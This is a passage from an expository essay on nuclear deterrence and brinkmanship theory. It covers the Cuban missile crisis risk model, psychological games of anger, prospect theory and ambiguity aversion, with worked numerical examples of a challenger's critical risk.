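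The daily risks are informed guesses. Dixit and colleagues chose 1 percent for October 16, when President Kennedy learned of the missiles. They chose 20 percent for October 24, when the American blockade of Cuba began, because Kennedy then put the chance of war at about that level. For October 28 they chose 100 percent, because American plans to attack Cuba would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had not given way that morning. They then worked backward from the last day to find when each side would concede.

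| Date in October | Risk if both sides defy | Chance that each side concedes | Risk of disaster that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 22 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 24 | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 26 | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| 27 | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 28 | 100% | 16% | 71% |

The last column shows the risk on a given day if the crisis has lasted that long. The sides with the most to lose concede early, so those left by the 27th are mostly very hard. That Saturday, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba.

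Dixit and colleagues put the risk over the whole crisis at nearly 60 percent, which seems too high under their own rules. In their model, a side concedes by October 22 unless its loss from a disaster would be less than about 4.3. The chance that both sides' losses would be that low is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 19 percent. Most of the model's crises therefore end early, and combining the daily chances gives a total risk of about 16 percent, counted from the first day. Their figure is close to the roughly 57 percent risk for a crisis that has already reached the Saturday.

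The results changed little when Dixit and colleagues set the highest possible cost of disaster anywhere from 5 to 20. The daily risks matter more, since defiance by both sides on Saturday is dangerous mainly because the model assumes a 75 percent risk. The model also cannot show why the two sides held out so long. Both may have been very hard or, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, may have underestimated the danger until the last two days.

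Officials in Washington disagreed about the chance of war. Ellsberg, who served in a working group during the crisis, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that the United States had so many more nuclear weapons that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg was astounded that more senior officials gave much higher estimates. He later decided that they were right. He had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

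Limiting the choice to conceding or defying also leaves out how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev got something in return for conceding. In a survey of earlier game-theoretic explanations of the crisis, Zagare (2014) judges that Schelling's does not fit the accepted account of what happened.

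Brinkmanship also fails if the danger continues after the other side complies. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. If Soviet leaders had thought Kennedy could not restrain officers like LeMay, they would have had little reason to give in.

### When anger makes revenge worth its cost

So far, the defender's payoffs have depended only on what happens. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs also depend on what the players believe. For example, losing a province may hurt more if the defender didn't expect it. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later extended the theory to beliefs that change during the game, which lets it represent anger at an unexpected move.

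The soft defender loses 10 by conceding and 50 by fighting a conventional war. Fighting leaves the challenger 50 worse off, because it loses 40 instead of gaining 10. The defender's *frustration* is the amount by which the best payoff it can now get falls short of the payoff it expected. In this example, each unit of frustration adds 0.1 to the value the defender places on each unit of harm to the challenger.

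If the defender thought an attack was impossible, it expected a payoff of 0. After an attack it can get at best −10, so its frustration is 10. Harming the challenger by 50 is then worth 0.1 × 10 × 50 = 50 to the defender. Fighting lowers its own payoff by only 40 compared with conceding, so it fights. If it had thought an attack was 50 percent likely, it would have expected −5. Its frustration would be 5 and the same harm would be worth only 25, so it would concede. The defender fights only if it had thought an attack less than 20 percent likely.

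Deterrence can then succeed or fail with the same material stakes. If everyone expects peace, an attack would enrage the defender, so the challenger holds back and the expectation proves correct. If everyone expects an attack, the defender is resigned to it and concedes, so the challenger attacks. The challenger's *p* therefore depends on what it thinks the defender expected. A series of small, predictable encroachments might provoke less revenge than one sudden attack of the same total size.

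Anger could make even a nuclear threat believable. If a nuclear war would cost each side 1,000, retaliating costs the defender 990 more than conceding and leaves the challenger 1,010 worse off. A fully surprised defender values that harm at 1,010, which exceeds the 990 it loses, so it retaliates. But this result depends on assuming that the value of revenge keeps growing in proportion to the harm, and no experiment can test that on such a scale.

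Few researchers have applied psychological games to armed conflict. *Dynamic Psychological Game Theory for Secure Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) Systems* (Hu, Sanjab and Saad, 2018) models a soldier who must stay in contact with a network of battlefield devices while an attacker tries to jam it. Each side wants to frustrate the other as well as to succeed. In simulations, a soldier with accurate beliefs about the attacker's psychology did up to 15 percent better than one in a conventional game. This result is not evidence of how real soldiers or governments behave.

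### Evidence on revenge and self-control

Most of the evidence that people pay for revenge involves small stakes. In an experiment published in 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter asked students to contribute money to group projects and let them pay to fine one another. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Most students still paid to fine people who had contributed little, although they could gain nothing by it. Students also reported more anger at someone who contributed little when the rest of the group had been generous. This fits the idea that anger depends on what people expect, but the students gave up only small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a leader would retaliate at the risk of his country.

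Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued in 2017 that the desire for revenge helps explain why nuclear retaliation is believable. The idea is most plausible after a devastating first strike, when the victim has little left to lose. It is less plausible when the threat is to start a nuclear war over an ally's province, because the defender still has its own cities to lose.

McDermott and another political scientist, Reid Pauly, connect emotion to brinkmanship in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They point out that somebody has to decide how to respond before an accident can become a nuclear war, unless a state has built a machine that retaliates automatically. They argue that the chance in brinkmanship comes from how people make that decision. Leaders may overreact to an accident, lose control of their emotions, or misread something that a subordinate or an ally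 of the enemy did without orders.

Leaders also differ in how well they cope with humiliation and provocation, and an adversary can never be sure how a particular leader will react. Ordinary human emotion is unpredictable enough that a leader can pose a real danger while in full control of his weapons and without pretending to be mad.

Some episodes of the Cuban crisis fit this account. In one, a Soviet submarine captain wanted his nuclear torpedo armed. According to a history by Serhii Plokhy that Dixit and colleagues summarize, the temperature on board had passed 50°C and tempers were frayed. The captain calmed down and surfaced, but American aircraft then dropped flares to take photographs. Thinking he was under attack, he ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared again. A signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which kept another officer, Vasili Arkhipov,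 outside long enough to see an American destroyer signal an apology. The captain then canceled the order. Khrushchev, by contrast, only protested when LeMay sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turnaround points toward Soviet airspace.

Such stories show that people under the same pressure can react very differently, but not how often someone would choose nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott do not estimate this frequency, so a challenger who accepts their argument has reason to set *p* above zero but cannot tell from it how far above.

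### Is accidental war too unlikely to deter anyone?

Brinkmanship theory depends on leaders being able to lose control of a crisis, and critics doubt that they often do. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published debate about the article, begins with the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on 1914. Trachtenberg argues that strategists based the idea of inadvertent war largely on a misreading of how the First World War began. In his account, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to keep the peace and let events take their course, rather than losing control of them. Other scholars dispute this reading.

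A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that wars are caused by decisions, not accidents. If so, the consequences of war can still deter leaders who have to decide what to do after a false alarm. Powell made a more formal version of the argument in 1985, reasoning that if both sides have rational leaders and forces that can survive an attack, limited attacks will stay limited and nothing is left to chance.

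Some critics also doubt that states gain much by manipulating risk. In the debate, Joshua Rovner suggests that threats that leave something to chance may neither give a state leverage nor cause escalation. Janice Gross Stein observes that the United States neither answered President Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine in kind nor gave in to them, but warned that it would respond to a nuclear attack with severe conventional force. Similarly, in *Threading the Needle* (2025), a state coerces a nuclear-armed adversary by keeping control, using a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the level of escalation the state wants to avoid.

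The best reply is that brinkmanship needs very little risk. When a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, a 1 percent chance of it is enough to deter. If nuclear powers had been through 20 serious crises, each with a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all of them would have been only 12 percent, so the record is evidence against risks that large. With a 1 percent risk in each, the chance would have been 82 percent, so a peaceful record is only weak evidence about whether the risk was 1 percent or zero. Schelling made the same point about a challenger that gets away with an attack, which doesn't show that attacking is safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

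Deterrence also depends on the risk that leaders perceive, which may be greater than the real one. In an earlier study of the Cuban crisis, Trachtenberg himself found that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side deliberately choosing it, and that they were willing to accept some risk of it. His interpretation of 1914 weakens the theory less than it seems to, because a leader who gives up trying to prevent a war is as dangerous to his opponent as one who has lost control.

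These replies give more support to the claim that a crisis between nuclear powers is frightening than to the claim that a state can adjust the danger finely enough to use it. Pauly and McDermott concede in the debate that the net effect of such threats is still unclear and that luck may have mattered more than people like to admit. In Powell's formula, much depends on whether a state will tolerate a 1 percent or a 3 percent risk, but in October 1962 officials of the same government disagreed about the danger far more widely than that.

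## What changes if the challenger weighs gains, losses and probabilities as people do in experiments?

The models so far differ in where the challenger's *p* comes from, but in nearly all of them the challenger uses *p* to choose the action with the higher expected utility. People in experiments often choose differently. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory*, a description of how people choose, and political scientists have since used it in place of expected utility in deterrence models.

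### How prospect theory values a gamble

In prospect theory, a person measures every outcome from a *reference point*, often the situation he is used to, and counts it as a gain or a loss. A *value function*, *v*, converts the gain or loss into how good or bad it feels. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it as

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*, and

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*.

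Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a gain or a loss multiplies its felt value by only about 1.84. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losing 10 feels 2.25 times as bad as gaining 10 feels good.

The person also doesn't multiply these values by the probabilities themselves. He uses a weight for each probability,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*),

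where *γ* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.11, an even chance gets 0.45, and a 95 percent chance gets 0.85. Unlikely losses therefore count for more than their probability, and likely ones for less. This *probability weighting* is separate from any error in judging the probability. A challenger may correctly believe that punishment has a 5 percent chance and still act as if the chance were higher.

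The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student gambles for money and asked which of several sure amounts the student would prefer to each gamble. The median student found a 5 percent chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95 percent chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. In another set of questions, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other half of the gamble paid about $202.

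### The province example again

An unpunished attack on the province is a gain of 10 relative to the status quo, and a punished one is a loss of 40. The value function turns these into 7.6 and −57.8. Suppose the challenger puts *p* at 0.1. The 90 percent chance of the gain gets a weight of 0.71 and the 10 percent chance of the loss gets 0.17, so the attack is worth 0.71 × 7.6 − 0.17 × 57.8, or about −4.4. The challenger therefore holds back, whereas under expected utility the same attack was worth 5 and it went ahead. The attack's value reaches zero at *p* = 0.046, so the critical risk is about 0.05 instead of 0.20.

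Next, suppose that the challenger lost the province to the defender some years ago, has never accepted the loss, and still regards holding the province as normal. An unpunished attack then only brings it back to its reference point, a value of 0. Holding back is a loss of 10, and a punished attack is a loss of 50. With *p* still at 0.1, holding back feels like −17.1 and attacking like −12.0, so the challenger attacks. Its critical risk is now about 0.18.

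The two cases differ only in that every payoff in the second is 10 lower. Under expected utility, the critical risk is 0.20 in both, because subtracting the same number from every outcome leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Under prospect theory, the reference point alone changes the critical risk nearly fourfold. A defender could therefore know the challenger's *p*, the value of the province and the damage from a reprisal, but still not know whether its threat was strong enough without knowing the challenger's reference point.

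Adding the parts of the theory one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| What the calculation includes | Critical risk, status quo neutral | Critical risk, status quo a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Diminishing sensitivity | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| All of these and probability weighting | 0.05 | 0.18 |

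Loss aversion halves the critical risk in the first case because it makes the punishment count for more than the prize. It has no effect in the second, where there are no gains to compare with the losses. Probability weighting makes the challenger more cautious in both cases because it exaggerates a small chance of punishment.

An analyst could account for loss aversion without prospect theory by using a larger *C*. Multiplying the 40 by 2.25 gives 90, and the ordinary formula then gives a critical risk of 0.1. But no single value of *C* works for both reference points.

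The same arithmetic applies to *compellence*, which means using a threat to make an adversary do something, such as leave territory it has taken. Strategists usually think compellence is harder than deterrence, but *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) points out that expected utility theory contradicts this view. In the province example, the final outcomes are the same whether the defender threatens the challenger to keep it out of the province or to make it leave. If the challenger has become used to owning the province, however, then, as in the second case, leaving is a loss of 10, staying unpunished is worth 0, and staying and being punished is a loss of 50. A perceived 0.1 probability of punishment would have kept the challenger out, but it will not make it leave.

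The formulas are least reliable for very small probabilities, where nuclear strategists would most like to use them. If punishment means a loss of 10,000 for the challenger, the 1992 parameters, with a neutral status quo, lower the critical risk from about one in 1,000 to roughly one in 22,000, so even a very dubious nuclear threat would work. But Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and they warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. A challenger that neglects them, as Vick feared, would not be deterred.

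### Do losses make a challenger reckless?

Political scientists often summarize prospect theory as a rule that people avoid risks when they are ahead and take risks when they are behind. This suggests that a challenger satisfied with the status quo is easy to deter and a dissatisfied one is hard to deter. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, reworked three standard deterrence games along these lines, keeping the usual incentives and replacing only the assumption that players are rational in the standard sense. The resulting model has conditions for successful deterrence, and causes of failure, that conflict with the conventional understanding. In later work with Florian Justwan, he argued that a modestly credible threat should be enough to deter a state that avoids risk, but that deterring one that accepts risk takes a much more credible threat.

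Lisa Carlson and Raymond Dacey examined the rule more closely in a series of papers that includes *Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game*. In that game, as in Slantchev's, a challenger whose threat meets resistance must go to war or back down. As Carlson and Dacey (2009) set out in *The assassin and the donor as third players*, a hard challenger makes the threat if it thinks the probability of resistance is below

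(*v*(defender gives in) − *v*(status quo)) / (*v*(defender gives in) − *v*(war)).

This is Ellsberg's critical risk with a value function applied to gains and losses. The probability of resistance includes resistance by hard defenders, who always resist, and by soft defenders who bluff.

In *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo* (2006), Carlson and Dacey modeled a challenger that faces a worsening status quo and is unsure what kind of defender it faces, and compared its choices under expected utility and prospect theory. They found that the familiar claims about challengers with a good or a bad status quo hold only under some conditions and are false under others. The challenger's choice depends not only on whether the status quo is a gain or a loss and how likely a loss is, but also on how the value of the status quo compares with the other payoffs.

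In the province example, the challenger that regards the status quo as a loss is easier to provoke than the one that regards it as neutral, but its critical risk of 0.18 still makes it slightly more cautious than an expected-utility maximizer. It must choose between a sure loss and a small chance of a much larger one, and people usually prefer the sure loss. Among Tversky and Kahneman's student subjects, 20 percent of choices about unlikely losses were risk-seeking, compared with 87 percent for losses with a probability of at least one half.

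The rule works better when the challenger is desperate. Suppose the challenger expects to lose a further 15 by doing nothing, as in an earlier example, and measures outcomes against owning the province. Then attacking unpunished is worth 0, holding back is a loss of 25 and a punished attack is a loss of 50. The critical risk, the probability of punishment above which the challenger holds back, is 0.5 under expected utility and about 0.64 under prospect theory. Between those two values, the challenger attacks even though expected utility favors holding back.

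Carlson and Dacey's other main result, reported in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008), is that the challenger's decision can be "remarkably sensitive" to the numbers in the model, including very small changes in the value of the status quo. The degree of sensitivity depends on the quality of the challenger's probability assessment and on how large the status quo's value is relative to the other payoffs.

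In the province example with a neutral status quo, a challenger with *p* = 0.05 is just deterred under prospect theory. If its position worsens by 0.15, on a scale where the province is worth 10, it attacks. In any model with a threshold, a small change can tip a challenger that is close to indifferent, but under prospect theory the threshold also moves more in proportion. When the status quo worsens by 1, the critical risk rises from 0.20 to 0.22 under expected utility, and from 0.046 to about 0.07, or by about half, under prospect theory. An improvement of 1 lowers the prospect theory figure to about 0.036, so a small deterioration weakens the threat more than an equal improvement strengthens it.

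### Does the game itself change?

Karl Sörenson's *Prospects of Deterrence* (2024) applies a prospect-theory function to a central deterrence game. This changes the probabilities with which the players choose their strategies, but not the general dynamics. He concludes that prospect theory usefully complements the standard assumptions but neither can nor should replace them. When discussing his earlier work, he explained that he keeps the rationality assumption because it "places an outer limit on how players can potentially behave" (Swedish Defence University, *Deterrence analysed in new PhD thesis*, 2022).

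The formulas make his result plausible. The value function never reverses the order of two certain outcomes, so a defender that would rather concede than fight a war of known cost still would. The weight on punishment always rises with *p*, so a more likely punishment always makes an attack less attractive. The one-sided game therefore still has one threshold, with the Deterrence Equilibrium above it and the Attack Equilibrium below.

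This is compatible with what Carlson and Dacey found. With a prior of 0.1 that the defender is hard, the one-sided game ends in an attack if the threshold is 0.20 or 0.18 and in peace if it is 0.05. The same two equilibria exist in all three cases, but the threshold determines which one occurs. In the mobilization game, soft defenders bluff 44 percent of the time against a challenger with a threshold of 0.20 and half the time if the threshold is 0.18. If it is 0.05, they have no need to bluff, because the challenger is already deterred. Ignoring prospect theory therefore makes little difference when working out what kinds of behavior deterrence can produce, but it can give the wrong answer about whether a particular threat will work.

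Prospect theory could also change the game itself, not only its numbers. Models usually give war a single value, but a war is a gamble. Suppose that a defender loses 10 by conceding the province. If it fights, it has a 25 percent chance of keeping the province at no cost and a 75 percent chance of losing 16. The expected loss from fighting is 12, so an expected-utility maximizer concedes and counts as soft. With the 1992 parameters, conceding has a value of −17.1 and fighting a value of −16.2, so the same defender fights and counts as hard. A challenger that works out the defender's interests by expected utility would wrongly set *p* at 0. Because defenders are usually trying to keep something they already have, this may make some threats more believable than the standard models imply. It does not make a threat of nuclear war more believable, because fighting one offers no comparable chance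 of avoiding loss.

### Evidence from rivalries and surveys

Berejikian and Justwan (2019), in *Testing a Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, looked for the effect of losses in the historical record. Knopf, Harrington and Pomper (2016), in *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making*, describe the version of the test first presented at a workshop, a statistical analysis of strategic rivalries between 1816 and 1999. For each state in a pair of rivals, Berejikian and Justwan worked out the best and worst sets of allies it might have had. They classed the state as facing losses if its actual alliances fell in the lower half of this range, and as enjoying gains otherwise.

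Deterrence failed more often when one or both rivals were facing losses, including in tests that controlled for other influences. States whose security was getting worse were also more likely to start military disputes, which goes against the common view that rising powers are the ones to worry about. States facing losses were even more likely to challenge a defender that had nuclear weapons. Berejikian and Justwan recommend that states avoid making their rivals feel less secure.

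These results fit prospect theory, but they fit expected utility nearly as well. A state with poor and worsening alliances may really be in danger, and expecting a bad future raises a rational challenger's critical risk too. Telling the two theories apart would require rivals with the same prospects who differ only in what they regard as normal, and such cases would be hard to find in alliance records. The researchers also chose to separate losses from gains at the midpoint between the best and worst alliances, and nothing shows that leaders in, say, 1875 felt the difference there.

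The policy advice holds despite this objection, because both theories support it, and prospect theory supports it more strongly. If compensation reduces the loss that the challenger feels under the status quo from 10 to 5, the challenger's critical risk falls from 0.20 to 0.10 under expected utility and from 0.18 to about 0.07 under prospect theory.

Experiments can change the wording of options while holding everything else fixed. In 2020 Berejikian and Zwald published a series of experiments on how the public judges risk in a crisis. They recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and gave them scenarios in which one state is protecting another. Respondents chose between options that would escalate the crisis and options that would not. Rewording the possible results of the military options alone changed how much risk respondents would accept, and so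 how willing they were to escalate.

That finding is about the reference point itself, which the study of rivalries could not isolate. But the respondents were members of the public, and most were probably picturing themselves on the side making the threat, so the finding bears more on *p* than on the challenger's critical risk. A challenger unsure whether voters will let the defender fight would have to guess how the defender's leaders will describe the options to those voters.

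People's choices can also depend on which other options they are offered. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports fourteen online surveys about an imagined American ground war in Iran. The expected deaths of American troops ranged from none mentioned to 40,000, and the alternative was a nuclear strike that would end those losses and kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. According to Scientific American, the researchers also offered some people a choice of either strike or no strike. More people then chose the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked less bad beside the other, including many who would otherwise have refused to strike at all. Expected utility theory cannot explain this, because adding a worse option should not make anyone choose a strike they would otherwise reject.

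### Who sets the reference point?

Tversky and Kahneman admitted that there was no formal theory of framing, and none of the deterrence models includes one. Berejikian and Zwald note that in an experiment, the experimenter fixes the reference point. Outside the laboratory, it may be whatever a person is used to, or something they only imagine. A government could measure gains and losses from its present position, from the borders it had a generation ago, from what it expected to have by now, or from what its rival has.

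Two governments can also choose reference points that make both see themselves as facing a loss. Harrington and Downer, in a chapter discussed below, mention the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain fought to keep remote, resource-poor islands that it would hardly have gone to war to acquire. Argentina, which held that Britain had taken the islands from it in 1833, could also count them as a loss. If a challenger quickly gets used to what it has seized and the defender never accepts the seizure, each will take risks to avoid what it sees as a loss, and each will think the other is seeking a gain.

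This freedom makes prospect theory easy to abuse. An analyst can explain an attack by saying that the attacker was facing losses, and restraint by saying that the state was content. Knopf and colleagues describe an example from the workshop. Morielle Lotan had found that military personnel who received warnings of a nuclear attack were often reluctant to pass them on, for fear of a false alarm. She and Janice Gross Stein argued that prospect theory could not explain this, because a warning makes people feel they are facing losses and should make them willing to gamble on launching. Knopf and colleagues reply that waiting was the gamble, since the warning might be true. The theory fits either reading until someone decides which option counts as the safe one.

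As with *p* and *C*, the analyst needs independent evidence for the reference point, such as what leaders told each other beforehand about what they considered theirs and what they could not accept. Berejikian and Justwan's measure is crude, but it meets this standard because they set the rule without considering whether a state attacked.

### Students, leaders and governments

Even with the right reference point, the 1992 parameters may not describe a head of government. Harrington and Downer argue in *Homo Atomicus* that leaders facing nuclear decisions have clear stakes, expert advice and every reason to think carefully, which make unthinking errors less likely. They add that economists can use a bias that appears on average across thousands of shoppers, but a nuclear strategist cares about one decision by one person. They also say that when a model is meant to guide policy, people's tendency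 to be bad at a problem does not change its best solution.

A defender may want to avoid biases in its own reasoning, but its threat has to deter a challenger who may be biased. Even a perfectly rational defender would therefore need to know how the challenger sees a threat in order to choose the right one.

On the first point, professional experience seems to offer less protection than Harrington and Downer suppose. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of choices between bets of up to $75,000 on the stock market, and 53 percent gave answers inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. They also cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the same pattern of risk attitudes as the students. Paying people according to their choices made little difference in most of the experiments they review. But the money managers answered a questionnaire in a few minutes without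 advisers, so these results do not show what a cabinet would do after a week of argument.

The point about single decisions is the strongest, and Tversky and Kahneman's own data support it. When students faced the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion, so a leader's caution in one kind of gamble is little guide to his behavior in another. The critical risk is very sensitive to how heavily a challenger weighs losses. With a neutral status quo and the other parameters unchanged, it is 0.13 for a challenger that weighs losses and gains equally and 0.03 for one that weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. The figure of 0.05 describes a median student and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three for any particular leader.

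Harrington and Downer also object that prospect theory describes individual choices, and they call it a category mistake to assume that a government has the same biases. No one has estimated a loss-aversion coefficient for a cabinet. Committees might cancel out their members' biases, or the members might have different reference points, as when a foreign minister thinks a disputed province was lost long ago and a general thinks it is still the country's own.

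They think the gap could be bridged. Biased individuals can have real power inside a large organization, and strong emotions can spread through a population until they override its earlier goals. Loss aversion, which seems tied to feelings of attachment, is a likely candidate to spread this way. On this view, the Falklands are an example of a whole country valuing something more because it already owned it.

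The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effects better than their size. We can reasonably expect a state to run more risk to keep or recover something than to acquire it, and its leaders not to respond to probabilities in strict proportion. There is much less reason to think that a given state's critical risk is 0.05 rather than 0.1. Knopf and colleagues judged the whole field similarly, concluding that behavioral economics offers useful insights but not yet a model that can predict what an adversary will do. These calculations also assume that the challenger has a definite *p* to weight, as the students did when the computer displayed the odds, but leaders in a crisis may have no such number.

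## What if the challenger cannot put a probability on punishment?

A Soviet leader in 1961 could have thought that the Americans might defend West Berlin but been unable to say whether the chance was 5 percent or 40 percent. Decision theorists call this *ambiguity*. They use *risk* for situations where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die.

Some theorists doubted that this difference mattered, because an observer can infer how likely a person thinks events are from enough of his choices about which to bet on. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose choices obey a few reasonable-looking rules acts as if he had a definite probability for every event. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes bets in which sensible people break those rules.

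### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each color, and the mixture in the other is unknown. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red in the known urn than on red in the unknown one, and the same goes for black.

If these choices revealed probabilities, such a person would think red and black were each less than 50 percent likely in the unknown urn. The two chances must add up to 100 percent, so no single probability fits both choices.

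In another version, one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins $100 whichever bet they choose, most people switch to black, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow, while red and yellow together could number anywhere from 30 to 90. The switch violates one of Savage's rules, the *sure-thing principle*, because the extra prize is the same for both bets.

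Ellsberg put these questions to leading decision theorists. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, gave answers that fit Savage's rules. Others, including Savage himself, broke the rules and stood by their choices after thinking them over. The questions were informal and the bets imaginary, so the answers show that careful people can break the rules but not how often leaders do.

Ellsberg concluded that people consider how much to trust an estimate as well as the estimate itself. He expected ambiguity where information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and gave the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as an example. A challenger often has only this kind of information about a defender's resolve.

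### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose the challenger in the province example believes only that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.4. The expected value of attacking, 10 − 50*p*, could then be anything from 7.5 to −10. The critical risk is still 0.2, which is inside the challenger's range for *p*, so the decision depends on how the challenger treats that range.

| How the challenger chooses | Value of *p* it acts on | Value of attacking | Decision |
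|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst | 0.40 | −10 | Holds back |
| Weighs worst and best equally | 0.225 | −1.25 | Holds back |
| Gives the worst a quarter of the weight | 0.14 | 3.1 | Attacks |
| Assumes the best | 0.05 | 7.5 | Attacks |

The challenger switches from attacking to holding back when the weight it gives the worst case reaches about 0.43. A fully cautious challenger holds back whenever the top of its range for the probability of punishment is above 0.2, and a fully optimistic one attacks whenever the bottom is below 0.2.

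Ellsberg's own rule mixes the worst case with a best estimate, and gives the estimate more weight the more a person trusts it. If the challenger's best estimate of the probability of punishment is 0.15, attacking is worth 2.5 by that estimate and −10 in the worst case. Although its best estimate favors attacking, the challenger holds back unless it gives that estimate a weight above 0.8. Ellsberg stressed that such a person doesn't expect the worst, but acts as if it were somewhat more likely than he thinks it is.

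When a challenger holds back, an analyst can't tell whether it is cautious because the threat is ambiguous or because it thinks punishment is likely. Ellsberg could tell the difference because he offered bets on both colors, whereas a challenger can bet only that it will escape punishment.

The difference shows when the outcome of holding back is ambiguous too. Suppose the challenger fears that if it waits, the defender will attack, leaving it with a payoff of −40. It puts the chance of this at 0.05 but thinks it could be as high as 0.5. Waiting is then worth −2 by its best estimate and −20 at worst. If its best estimate of *p* is 0.25 and its worst is 0.4, attacking is worth −2.5 by its best estimate and −10 at worst. Waiting is slightly better by the best estimates, but a challenger that assumes the worst attacks.

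Ellsberg thought that caution about ambiguity would usually favor the status quo, because people know the risks of what they already do. But in a crisis, the status quo may be the more ambiguous choice, and a cautious state may start a war for that reason.

### How wrong can an estimate be?

A challenger may not trust even the ends of its range. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposes a method that uses neither probabilities nor a fixed worst case. The decision maker first sets the worst outcome it can accept. For each option, it works out how wrong its estimates could be before the outcome became unacceptable, then chooses the option that leaves the most room for error.

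Suppose the challenger estimates *p* at 0.1, which makes an attack worth 5. If it requires an expected value of at least 0, attacking meets that requirement as long as the estimate is too low by no more than 0.1. If it can accept −5, the estimate can be too low by up to 0.2. Holding back is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so it meets both requirements however wrong the estimate is. The challenger therefore has a reason to attack only if it needs a gain. If it needs at least 2, it must attack, because holding back yields 0, but the estimate can then be too low by at most 0.06.

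When waiting is uncertain too, the method can reverse a state's preference as the loss it can bear changes. Suppose a state expects to lose 10 by waiting and 30 by attacking, but understands the consequences of attacking better. Each step of error in its estimates could add 10 to its loss from waiting and 5 to its loss from attacking. If the state can bear a loss of at most 40, waiting tolerates three steps of error and attacking two, so it waits. If it can bear a loss of 70, waiting tolerates six steps and attacking eight, so it attacks.

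Ben-Haim applies this to Israel in 1967. Egypt's military build-up in the Sinai resembled one in 1960 that had ended peacefully, and President Johnson had made clear that the United States would not support an Israeli first strike. Waiting looked better on the best available understanding. But if that understanding was wrong, an attack on Israel's few, vulnerable airfields could have been disastrous. On June 4, 12 of the 14 cabinet ministers voted to attack the next morning. Ben-Haim claims only that the ministers could have used his method, not that they did.

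The method depends heavily on judgments about how much loss is acceptable and how an error about waiting compares with an error about attacking. In the example, if a step of error added only 5 to the loss from waiting, waiting would always be better. Ben-Haim accepts that analysts cannot calculate these quantities in real cases and offers the method as an aid to discussion. The method is therefore of little use for predicting what a challenger will do, but it shows that a state can think peace is probably better than war and still reasonably choose war, a danger that the usual condition for deterrence leaves out.

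### Should a defender be vague on purpose?

A defender can create ambiguity by not saying whether or how it would respond to an attack. For decades, the United States has had an official policy of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan against China.

Vagueness may help a defender whose plain statement would not be convincing enough to deter. A challenger that would attack if a clear statement left it sure that *p* was 0.1 may hold back if a vague one leaves it with a range from 0.05 to 0.4, provided it assumes the worst. Vagueness about the severity of punishment can work the same way. Suppose the challenger puts *p* at 0.15 but knows only that punishment would leave it between 5 and 100 worse off. Attacking is worth 7.75 if the punishment is the mildest possible and −6.5 if it is the most severe, so a challenger that assumes the worst holds back.

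In Riedel and Sass's *Ellsberg games* (2014), a player can deliberately create ambiguity by choosing its move with a draw from an urn of unknown mixture, instead of rolling dice with known odds as in ordinary game theory. This creates equilibria that ordinary probabilities cannot produce. Riedel and Sass first developed the idea in *The Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, which assumes that players dislike ambiguity, an assumption that favors vague threats.

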